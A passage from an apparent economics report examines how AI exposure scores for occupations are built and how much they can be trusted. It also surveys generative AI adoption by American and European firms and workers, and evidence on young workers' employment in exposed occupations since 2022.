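Because of the threshold, a task with 100 recorded uses counts as much toward the 33 percent as one with 100,000. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Claude does a third of computing work or that a third of programmers use it. A task that scored 0 in 2023 can't count, however often people now use Claude for it.

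Microsoft built a similar measure from conversations with its chatbot Copilot. It matches each conversation to one of O\*NET's 332 broader work activities and accounts for how often Copilot succeeded and whether it helped with at least a moderate part of the activity. According to Yin and Ogut's *Who Uses AI?* (2026), the sample was about 200,000 conversations from September 2024. Copilot's users resemble the American workforce more closely than Claude's do, but a sample from 2024 is weak evidence about current models.

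The Bureau of Labor Statistics built its four exposure categories from two measures of AI usage and three of what AI could do. It converted each measure's scores to percentile ranks, then took the median rank for usage and the median rank for capability. A clustering algorithm then sorted 831 occupations into the four categories. Combining measures should reduce the influence of any one of them, but these five are not independent. One of the capability measures applies Eloundou and colleagues' scheme with an older OpenAI model, and Anthropic's measure uses their scores in its first step. Because the categories are based on ranks, there would be a "very high" category even if AI could do very little, and the categories could stay the same even if every occupation's exposure doubled.

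### Sensitivity to the rater, the users and the weights

Most researchers now label tasks with a language model instead of by hand, and in 2026 several teams tested how much the results depend on the model. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the same tasks and essentially the same instructions that Eloundou and colleagues had written. Average exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent depending on the model, and some pairs of models agreed on as few as 57 percent of tasks. Anthropic's Claude rated accountants as highly exposed and Google's Gemini rated them much lower, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* In a study of county employment, the estimated effect of exposure was negative and significant with one model's scores, but positive and indistinguishable from zero with another's.

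Occupations' rankings by exposure seem to be more stable than their scores. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used three newer models to score about 18,000 tasks on a somewhat different measure, whether AI could learn the task by trial and error. The models gave different average scores but ranked the occupations similarly. The rankings can therefore help someone compare two careers that are far apart on the list, but not estimate how many jobs are exposed.

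Usage-based measures don't rely on a model's ratings, but they depend on who the users are. Yin and Ogut report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of its business traffic, but employ 3.4 percent of American workers. They estimated the relationship between exposure and employment ten times, changing only the source of the usage data, and the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. Changing the date of the data alone produced most of that range. With Anthropic's first release of consumer data, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average had employment 0.12 percentage points lower. With the fifth release, fourteen months later, the difference was 0.22 points. Between those releases, 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking.

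They also tried to correct for this by dividing each occupation's score by how overrepresented it was among Claude's users. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers then replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top of the ranking. The change shows how much the ranking depends on who uses Claude, but the corrected ranking isn't obviously better. Cashiers hardly appear in the conversations, so the correction raises their score a lot, whether the reason is that they have no access to AI at work or that it can't do much of their job.

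AI companies also usually don't know the occupations of the users in their conversation logs. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared the logs with a national survey that showed workers the ten most important activities in their occupation and asked which they did with generative AI. OpenAI's data put more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations under "Edit written materials or documents", an activity that O\*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4 percent of workers. Most people edit as part of something else, such as preparing a report or a legal document, and the software that sorts the conversations can't identify that larger task. This error would tend to lower the measured coverage of a paralegal whose letters look like anyone else's. The survey and the logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed poorly, with no correlation between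 any two above 0.4.

A third group of tests examines how the information given to a model affects its labels. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, compared models that labeled tasks unaided with the same models after they had read relevant news articles, research abstracts and O\*NET descriptions of working conditions. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, changed over 20 percent of the unaided labels and less than 1.6 percent of the evidence-based ones. In a sample of 200 tasks where the two approaches disagreed, a panel of five preferred the evidence-based label 70 percent of the time. The panel consisted of the researchers and their colleagues, who often disagreed with each other. Stability is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a model that always reads the same article will tend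 to give the same answer whether or not the article is right.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which presents the same team's later index, reports that giving seven models evidence cut the number of Americans in occupations with exposure above one half from 69 million to 39 million. But the evidence did not make the models consistently better at identifying the tasks people use Claude for. The table below uses a version of the index in which the team weighted the seven models to match Claude use more closely. It shows the number of workers in occupations above the same cutoff, and the rows differ only in how much credit they give to tasks that need added software.

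| Credit for tasks that need added software | 2023 scores (millions of workers) | 2026 index (millions of workers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 45.0 |

The invented paralegal would be below the cutoff in the top row and above it at half credit. Mouchel and colleagues argue that the right amount of credit can't be settled with data, because it depends on how much a possible future tool should count as exposure today. There is some evidence for a middle value, though, since the 2023 scores correlate most strongly with recorded Claude use across occupations at half credit (0.64, against 0.51 with no credit and 0.58 with full credit).

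The choice of credit also changes the ranking. At half credit, the 2023 scores and the 2026 index rank occupations very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92. If only direct exposure counts, the correlation falls to 0.54. Even at half credit, some occupations' scores change greatly. Paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86, and court reporters, who transcribe hearings live, fall from 0.96 to 0.21.

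### What the scores predict

Surveys have measured AI adoption since 2024, so there is some evidence to compare exposure scores with. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* is too pessimistic about adoption when it claims that no such evidence exists yet, so nobody can know whether the scores are correct.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke 2026) uses a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers, interviewed face to face in 35 European countries. Overall, 12 percent used generative AI at work. The share was 1.5 percent among the fifth of workers in the least exposed occupations and nearly a quarter among the most exposed fifth. Henseke's index applies Eloundou and colleagues' scheme to an international survey of what workers do. The original 2023 human ratings gave much the same result, with slightly less precision, so they predicted fairly well where adoption would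 start, at least over the following year.

But about three in four workers in the most exposed fifth were not using the technology. Adoption was 10.1 percentage points higher in occupations one standard deviation more exposed, and about half of that difference disappeared when Henseke compared workers with similar education, computer use, employers and industries. Exposure was more strongly linked to use among graduates, in jobs with more problem-solving and where employees had a say in how the workplace was run. The link was also stronger in countries where more people used computers at work and received training. Workplace size made no clear difference.

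Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explain 5 to 53 percent of the variation in US adoption across occupations and 7 to 44 percent across tasks, depending on the score. Clerical occupations have high scores but low adoption, possibly because of privacy rules or weaker technical skills. Only 7.6 percent of receptionists and information clerks said they used generative AI for work. Jobs with more autonomy tended to have higher adoption than their scores implied. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combined several scores into one corrected measure, but its rank correlation with worker-reported use in 2024 was only 0.28 across 333 occupations. Survey noise probably explains some of that weakness, because many occupations had few respondents.

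The scores are much better at separating office work from manual work than at predicting which office tasks people will hand over first. Mouchel and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that the 2023 scores rate as feasible, where people used Claude for one task and not the other. The scores correctly identified the task people used Claude for 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Mouchel and colleagues' own models were right 64 to 67 percent of the time.

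Massenkoff and McCrory compared observed exposure with the Bureau's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional 10 points of coverage. By that estimate, an occupation with programmers' 75 percent coverage would grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than one with no coverage, which is a small gap compared with the usual differences between occupations. The 2023 scores alone showed no relationship with the projections.

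Massenkoff and McCrory treat the link, which they call slight, as some validation of their measure. The link is between two forecasts that may not be fully independent, because the Bureau's forecasters have used exposure research. Massenkoff and McCrory also say the Bureau's past projections have predicted little more than a simple extension of past trends would have. When Yin and Ogut adjusted for who uses Claude, the link shrank from 0.70 to 0.38 points of growth for each standard deviation of exposure. A proper test needs employment figures from after the scores were published, and researchers have only a few years of those.

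### From a gap to a speed

An exposure score helps set the ceiling of a logistic curve, because a firm can't use a language model for work the model can't do. It doesn't help set the start date or the rate k. Telephone switching would have scored as exposed in 1919, but the last manual exchange wasn't converted until 59 years later. Two occupations that both score 0.6 today could be automated decades apart.

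Repeated measurements of observed exposure could supply the missing rate, k. If the 94 percent is the ceiling for computer and mathematical work, 33 percent coverage is 35 percent of the way there. If coverage reached 45 percent a year later, k would be about 0.53, and the curve would reach nine tenths of the ceiling in about four more years. If coverage reached only 36 percent, k would be about 0.14, and reaching that point would take about 19 more years. A nine-point difference in the second measurement could therefore decide whether the change outpaces retirement.

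Those sums treat the measure as more reliable than it is. Computing's share of consumer conversations with Claude rose from 28 to 36 percent after Anthropic launched its coding tool, then fell back to 32, within fourteen months. Coverage could rise because programmers had switched to Claude from another company's product, without any rise in overall AI use. It could also stall while use was growing fast, because the threshold is a share of sampled traffic, so few new tasks would cross it if every kind of use doubled. The ceiling is uncertain too. If Claude only ever assisted people, coverage could not pass 50 percent, because assistance gets half weight. The 94 percent describes the models of 2023, so the gap could close even as the amount of work that AI can do but people don't yet give it grows.

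A rising share of automated use would be more informative about jobs than rising coverage, because it would show people handing over whole tasks. Anthropic could publish the two figures separately, using the same list of tasks each time. Repeated surveys measure adoption better than any one company's records, because they include people who don't use AI and people who use a competitor's. Bick and colleagues asked about individual tasks in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 people in each. Samples of that size are large enough to track broad kinds of work from one quarter to the next, but probably not a single occupation such as paralegals.

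## How fast generative AI has spread, by surveys of workers and firms

In the autumn of 2026, about a quarter of American firms said they used AI. In August, about 40 percent of American workers said they used generative AI, which produces text or images. Other careful surveys from the past year give figures from 12 to 78 percent, mostly because researchers ask different people different questions and count the answers differently.

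### Firms

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks firms in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in "any of its business functions", and the share rose to about 17 percent.

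The rate has climbed steadily since. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's table of the Bureau's results, shows 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 and 24.6 percent in early October 2026. If every firm eventually uses AI, those two figures give a k of about 0.5, roughly the rate at which hybrid corn spread in Georgia. A lower ceiling would give a higher k, and it is too early to tell from the data which ceiling is right.

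The Bureau changed the question again on October 19 to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two surveys gave 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

Short-term changes in this series can be misleading. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing that AI use among firms with at least 250 employees had fallen from about 14 to 12 percent over the summer, which suggested that large companies were losing interest. When Willison redrew the chart a year later, the rate for those firms on the broader question had risen from about 30 percent in early 2026 to 41 percent in October.

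Official surveys elsewhere also show fast growth. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, asks firms with ten or more employees each year whether they use any of several AI technologies. Eight percent did in 2023, 13.5 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025. Statistics Canada asks firms whether they used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past 12 months. The share that said yes doubled from 6.1 percent in the spring of 2024 to 12.2 percent a year later. About 9 percent of American firms said yes to a similar question in June 2025, but it covered only the previous two weeks.

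### Workers

Bick, Blandin and Deming run a quarterly national online survey that asks employed Americans aged 18 to 64, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share answering yes rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. It was 40.5 percent in August 2026, according to Harvard's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the newest results.

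A fall of nearly five points in three months is hard to explain by sampling error alone, and the reason isn't clear. Workers probably weren't giving up on AI, because firms reported more use over the same summer. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* also reports that the share of adults who used AI at least six days a week, for any purpose, rose from 8 percent in March to 19 percent in August. A change in who answered the survey seems more likely, but confirming that will take data from the next few quarters.

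In a Census Bureau household survey in March 2026, 55 percent of workers said they had used AI for at least one of 11 listed work tasks, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). The most common use was searching for information, at 37 percent, followed by writing and coming up with ideas, at 32 percent each.

Henseke's figure of 12 percent across 35 European countries comes from interviews held mostly in the first half of 2024, and national rates ranged from under 3 percent to about a quarter. The American survey found 33 percent in August 2024. Some of that gap is real, but the Europeans were a random sample interviewed face to face, while the Americans answered online, and people who take online surveys are probably quicker to try a chatbot. The Danish survey of late 2024 found much higher rates than either because it covered only 11 occupations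 exposed to AI.

### Why the rates differ

The surveys in this table took place within about five months of each other, so growth explains little of the difference between them.

| Who answered | What counted as use | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, each counted once (Census Bureau) | AI in any business function, past two weeks | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by employees | The same | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
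| Executives, weighted by employees (Atlanta Fed) | Any of seven kinds of AI | Nov 2025 | 78% |
| The same executives | Language models that generate text | Nov 2025 | 54% |
| Workers (Bick, Blandin and Deming) | Generative AI for the job, at all | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| The same workers | At least once in the past week | Nov 2025 | 35% |
| The same workers | Daily in the past week | Nov 2025 | 12% |
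| Workers (Census Bureau) | AI for any of 11 tasks | Mar 2026 | 55% |

The weighted Census figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and most of the others come from Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the adoption rate because large firms use AI more. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but employ only 27 percent of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up under 1 percent and employ 56 percent.

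The widest gap between the surveys is 60 points, with executives giving a higher figure than the Census Bureau's. Weighting the Bureau's answers by employees closes only 14 of those points, so differences in sampling and counting can't be the main reason for this gap, although Allen thinks they are the main reason the surveys disagree.

How the question is asked probably explains much of the rest. The Atlanta Fed asked executives about seven kinds of AI, including robotics and machine learning for data processing, and a list reminds people of things they would otherwise forget. The same happens with workers, 55 percent of whom reported using AI when the Census Bureau listed 11 tasks, compared with 43 percent when Bick and colleagues asked a single question a month earlier. Allen notes that executives may also feel pressure to say their firms use AI. About a tenth of respondents for firms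 in the Census survey say they don't know.

Surveys agree much better about daily AI users than about occasional ones, so daily use is probably the safer figure to compare. In the Census Bureau's household survey, 24 percent of the people who had used AI for work said they had used it every day in the past week. That is 13 percent of all workers, close to the 12 percent that Bick and colleagues found. *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (North State Journal, 2026) also reports 12 percent using AI daily in the autumn of 2025, while nearly half used it at least a few times a year.

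### Next to the personal computer and the internet

Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet had at the same age. Bick, Blandin and Deming count from each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Three years after those dates, about 20 percent of American adults used a personal computer, 30 percent the internet and 55 percent generative AI, at work or elsewhere. According to their tracker, generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time computers took.

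The starting dates affect the result. Apple was selling personal computers in 1977, and software developers could pay to use OpenAI's language models in 2020. Counting from those dates would make both technologies appear to have spread more slowly. Because computers already took much longer, generative AI's lead would look slightly smaller.

Comparing adoption rates for generative AI, personal computers and the internet ignores what each cost to adopt. The IBM PC started at $1,565 without a disk drive, and an office that paid that much for a clerk's machine had usually decided what the clerk would do with it. A worker can try a chatbot for free on a computer the employer bought years ago. Generative AI has spread quickly partly because it runs on computers and the internet, so a 40 percent adoption rate is weaker evidence of commitment than the same rate was for computers.

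Hours of use are also missing from the comparison, and for generative AI they are low.

### Hours of use and time saved

The tracker estimates that Americans spent 5.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI in August 2026 and that it saved them 2.1 percent of their hours. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist 2026) gives the May figures as 6.3 and 2.2 percent. If users work a 40-hour week, the average user spent about five hours a week using AI in August and saved about two.

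Two fifths of workers now use generative AI, but for only a twentieth of working hours. Tractors showed the opposite pattern in 1940, when they supplied most farm horsepower although most farms still had no tractor.

Users estimate the time savings themselves. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, people who used generative AI in the past week say how many extra hours they would have needed without it, with "more than 4" as the highest option. Someone who saves 15 hours therefore gives the same answer as someone who saves five.

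Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, allowed for larger savings in a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026. In that survey, 33 percent of workers saved at least an hour a week. Nine percent saved eight hours or more and accounted for over half of all the hours saved. If everyone saved only the minimum for their group, the average would be 0.96 hours per worker (0.09 × 8 + 0.24 × 1), or 2.4 percent of a 40-hour week. The tracker's 2.1 percent therefore looks slightly low, unless respondents exaggerated their savings.

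Survey respondents may well exaggerate how much time AI saves them, since some probably forget to count the time they spend fixing what the chatbot wrote. In the Census Bureau's household survey, 10 percent of the people who had used AI in the previous week said it saved them no time, and 3 percent said it made the work take longer.

How time savings are spread across workers affects how easily an employer can cut jobs. Twenty people who each save two hours a week free up the equivalent of one full-time job, but the employer can cut that job only by rearranging the work of all twenty. Cutting a job is much easier when five people on one team each save a day a week. The 9 percent are probably a better guide than the average to where employers could cut staff.

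### What speeds adoption

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* compares access to new models to flipping a light switch, since chatbot users get each improvement as soon as the company releases it, without installing anything. By contrast, farmers with steel-wheeled tractors had to pay for new wheels or a conversion to get rubber tires.

AI prices are also falling fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. At that pace, a job that costs a firm $1,000 a month to run through a model would cost about $77 a month a year later. This matters much more to an insurer deciding whether to run every claim through a model than to someone using a free chatbot, and the insurer's use is closer to the kind that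 replaces people.

Employers can also speed up adoption. Chatbot use in the Danish survey ranged from 41 percent where employers did nothing to 93 percent where they gave encouragement, a tool and training. The gap overstates what encouragement would do elsewhere, because Humlum and Vestergaard did not assign employers to these groups at random, and managers are more likely to buy chatbots for staff who already find them useful. But employers had plenty of room to do more. They encouraged use for 43 percent of the workers surveyed and banned chatbots for only 6 percent. Only 39 percent of the encouraged workers had training on offer, so fewer than one in five of all workers surveyed got encouragement, a tool and training.

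Henseke cites a study by Bick and other economists that attributes most of the gap between American and European adoption to differences in workers, firms and employer encouragement. If that is right, much of Europe could catch up quickly, because employers can change their chatbot policies in a week.

### What slows it

Most firms that use AI use it in only a few business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of American firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 used it in three or fewer of the 15 functions the Census Bureau listed. Using it in more functions usually means changing other work too, as AT&T found with dial telephones.

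Brookings lists privacy, security, liability and poor data among the obstacles to adoption, and expects tighter limits in law, finance and medicine. Surveys only partly support this. In November 2025, 63 percent of workers in finance used generative AI for work, one of the highest rates of any industry, as did 62 percent in professional services, which includes law firms. In early October 2026, health care and social assistance businesses used AI slightly more than other firms. Regulation may restrict only some uses of AI in these industries, so that a doctor could have a chatbot write to an insurer but not read a scan.

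Someone also has to check the output, and cheap drafts mean more to check. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, sets out the arithmetic. Let m be the share of output that software can check automatically and c the share of the remaining checking that staff have time to do. Then

share of output checked = m + (1 − m) × c.

Suppose an insurer's software can check 20 percent of its letters and staff have time to check half of the rest, so 60 percent get checked. If AI doubles the number of letters and the staff stays the same size, staff can check only a quarter of the rest, and the share checked falls to 40 percent. The insurer then has to accept more unchecked letters, hire checkers or write fewer letters. If software could check everything, staff time would no longer be a limit. Programmers can run automatic tests on their code, which may be one reason they have adopted AI so quickly.

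Gan's evidence for this pressure is limited so far. At ICLR, a large AI conference, each paper has had about four reviews since 2021 even as submissions grew, but since 2022 reviews have become shorter and reviewers have become less confident in them. Tired reviewers or weaker papers could also explain this pattern.

A lack of skills is the remaining obstacle. Agrawal, Kim and Tambe (2026), in *From Mainframes to Machine Learning*, compared the skills firms sought in job advertisements with those on workers' résumés. The gap was wide when a technology was new, narrowed as firms and workers adjusted, and widened again once the technology was old and few people still knew it. Firms were short of managers and coordinators as well as technical staff. If AI follows the same path, this obstacle should shrink over the next few years. In Denmark, the most common reason people gave for not using ChatGPT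 was that they needed training, which is among the easier problems to fix.

### Wide access and fast substitution

AI reached many workers quickly, but the evidence doesn't support the common argument that it will therefore replace them just as quickly. Bick and colleagues describe American adoption as "widespread but shallow", because in most occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of workers use it. Henseke found no detectable effect of adoption on the tasks European workers reported doing. Even in Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, total hours had not changed by the end of 2024.

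Most firms also report that AI has not changed their total employment. The Census Bureau has twice asked how AI affected a business's total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent reported an increase, 2.6 percent a decrease and 94.6 percent no change. Two years later the figures were 2.3, 2.0 and 95.7 percent. Tabarrok presents these as shares of all firms, but they are probably shares of firms that use AI. Only about 5 percent of firms used AI in the first round, so if the figures covered all firms, nearly every user would have reported an effect on jobs. If they cover only users, the result is a little stronger, because even firms that use AI mostly saw no change.

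Surveys of workers don't detect substitution well. They count only people who have jobs, so a call center agent who was replaced in March doesn't appear in the May survey. They also miss AI that runs without a worker. If a firm installs software that answers the phone and none of its remaining staff use a chatbot, measured adoption among its workers would be zero. According to Brookings, 77 percent of the tasks that businesses ran through Anthropic's API, which is used to build software, were automated. In the chatbot, about half of the use was to help a person with the work.

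Many people use chatbots, but for few hours, and neither fact shows whether fast substitution is coming. The Census Bureau's questions to firms are more likely to detect it, but only if the respondent knows why the firm hired fewer people. The next section covers employment records, which don't depend on anyone's explanation.

### Firms' plans as forecasts

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, so anyone can check the answers against later surveys. Allen found that about 9 percent of firms in early 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and about 9 percent were using it by the end of June.

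Firms' next forecast was nearly as accurate. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI and 22 percent expected to be using it within six months. Actual use averaged 21.1 percent across the six surveys from May to July 2026, about one point below the forecast.

Firms' forecasts of their own AI use over the summer were too low. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, in surveys running up to early May, between 20 and 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI in six months. By early October, five months after the last of these surveys, 24.6 percent were using it. Extending the trend of the previous six months in a straight line would have been less accurate, giving about 21.5 percent.

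That is a good record compared with the forecasts in earlier sections, but the test was easy. Six months is a short horizon, and many of the firms that say they expect to use AI already do. The total could also be correct even if some firms dropped their plans while others adopted AI without planning to. The Bureau could check this, because the same firms answer its survey several times in a year.

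*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent.

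A cut of 0.7 percent over three years is about a quarter of a percent a year. If workers retire at 2.5 percent a year, the rate used earlier for farmers, employers could make the whole cut by leaving about one retirement in ten unfilled. But this is an average, and a few firms could still make large cuts that hurt their workers.

The executives' forecasts could be wrong in either direction. They used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so they may not know what it can do. Allen suggests they may also expect too much of it, because senior leaders are under pressure to present AI as a source of efficiency. Employees in the same study expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. The two groups' forecasts conflict, and nobody will be able to check them until about 2029.

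## Employment in the most exposed occupations since 2022

American employment records show that total employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the number of people in their early twenties in those occupations has fallen. Economists disagree mainly about how much of that decline is due to AI.

### Payroll records to June 2026

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million workers at American firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked monthly employment from January 2021 to June 2026 at a fixed set of ADP's clients, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent after November 2022, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. The 19 percent shortfall described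 earlier applies only to workers aged 22 to 25, who make up less than a tenth of the sample.

Employers opened that gap by hiring less. Young people left or lost jobs less often after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Layoffs would have pushed up the rate of job exits in exposed occupations. Starting salaries for young people showed no clear relationship with exposure, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

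A cut in hiring quickly reduces employment in this age group because nobody stays in it for more than four years. If everyone started work at 22, and employers cut hiring into exposed jobs by 22 percent at the end of 2022 and kept it there, the shortfall would grow evenly for four years, reaching 15 percent after 32 months and 20 percent after 43. The measured shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026, almost exactly on that path. A widening gap therefore doesn't prove that hiring is still falling. After a single lasting cut, the gap should level off around the end of 2026. If it keeps widening through 2027, employers are probably still reducing hiring.

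A firm in trouble might also shed exposed jobs simply because it has a lot of them. To allow for this, earlier versions of the study compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, and found relative declines of 13 percent by July 2025 and 16 percent by September. The August 2026 version no longer leads with this comparison. The within-firm estimates still point to a decline, but their precision depends on which firms are in the sample, and they changed more than the simple comparison did when the team improved its data processing.

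The American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources show similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ in education, health care and government, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the exposed jobs. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference. The 19 percent figure is probably too high for the country as a whole but about right for office industries.

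### Other records of young workers

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used US government records that link employers to their workers. These records don't list occupations, so Tucker compared industries within each state. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable.

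Tucker also reports that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the same rate in a smaller workforce means fewer hires. If an industry has 100 young workers and hires 30 a year, its hiring rate is 30 percent. If it shrinks to 88 young workers and hires 26, the rate is still about 30 percent, but four fewer people a year get a job.

Massenkoff and McCrory found a weaker version of the pattern in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the American unemployment rate. Each month, about 2 percent of 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job in an occupation with no recorded AI use, and that rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a difference that is barely statistically significant. It did not fall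 for workers over 25. Some of the young workers who didn't start jobs in these occupations may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school.

France has a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer people also left their jobs, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. Many young people start on fixed-term contracts, so the fall in permanent hires doesn't show how many fewer found work.

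The Danish records are the strongest evidence against AI as the cause, because firms that had adopted chatbots did not drive the decline in young workers' employment there. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no difference in hiring, departures or the number of jobs created and cut between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't, even where employers supplied a chatbot and training.

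If chatbots were replacing beginners, job losses should be larger where people use them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that such comparisons can mislead, because firms that adopt AI differ from others and because a firm may hire less when it expects to buy AI later. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before most firms had software that could complete a long task alone.

### The whole workforce

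Studies of workers of all ages have mostly found little effect on employment. Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure, a measure of recorded Claude use, with unemployment among the 30 percent with none. The gap had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that they could detect a rise of about one percentage point, so they would see a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled the exposed group's unemployment from 3 to 6 percent. But one percent of that quarter of the American workforce is about 400,000 people, and they could miss a smaller loss.

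*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 research summary from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, uses a different exposure score and reaches the same result. Between 2022 and 2026, the unemployment rate rose 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed.

The Yale Budget Lab tracked the share of workers in each occupation for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brookings reports that these shares changed only slightly faster than they had after the arrival of computers and the internet, and that the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. The share of workers in highly exposed jobs stayed steady.

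That measure could hardly have picked up the young workers' losses. In the ADP sample, 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations made up less than 6 percent of all workers in 2022, so a one-fifth drop in their number would be only about 1 percent of the workforce. The Yale and ADP findings can both be right.

Ahn and Carollo (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, did find an effect on the wider workforce. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, they grouped workers by exposure and by how often employers in their industry sought AI skills in job advertisements. Unemployed people from jobs that ranked high on both measures had a larger fall in their chances of finding work than other unemployed people. The chance of losing such a job changed about as much as it did for other jobs. They estimate that language models have raised the natural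 rate of unemployment, the rate that remains when the economy is neither booming nor in a slump, by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 340,000 people. The estimate is very uncertain, and they note that hiring in these jobs had recently begun to recover.

### Rival explanations

Several other things happened around the time of ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. Technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, started to cut back. A tax change in 2022 stopped American firms from immediately deducting the cost of software development. Office workers were also working from home more, which makes beginners harder to train.

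Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these by comparing occupations that were alike in a given respect. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records since 2018. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Compared among occupations with similar | Gap, November 2022 to June 2026 (percentage points) | 95 percent range |
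|---|---|---|
| Nothing held equal | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Amount of remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Accounting for interest rates doesn't change the results in the table, but the test is weak. It uses estimates of how jobs responded to rate changes before 2020, which mostly reflect factories and construction. Tucker, using a different method, concluded that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising rates but before ChatGPT was released. However, the ADP gap kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall, so rates alone can't easily explain why hiring stayed low.

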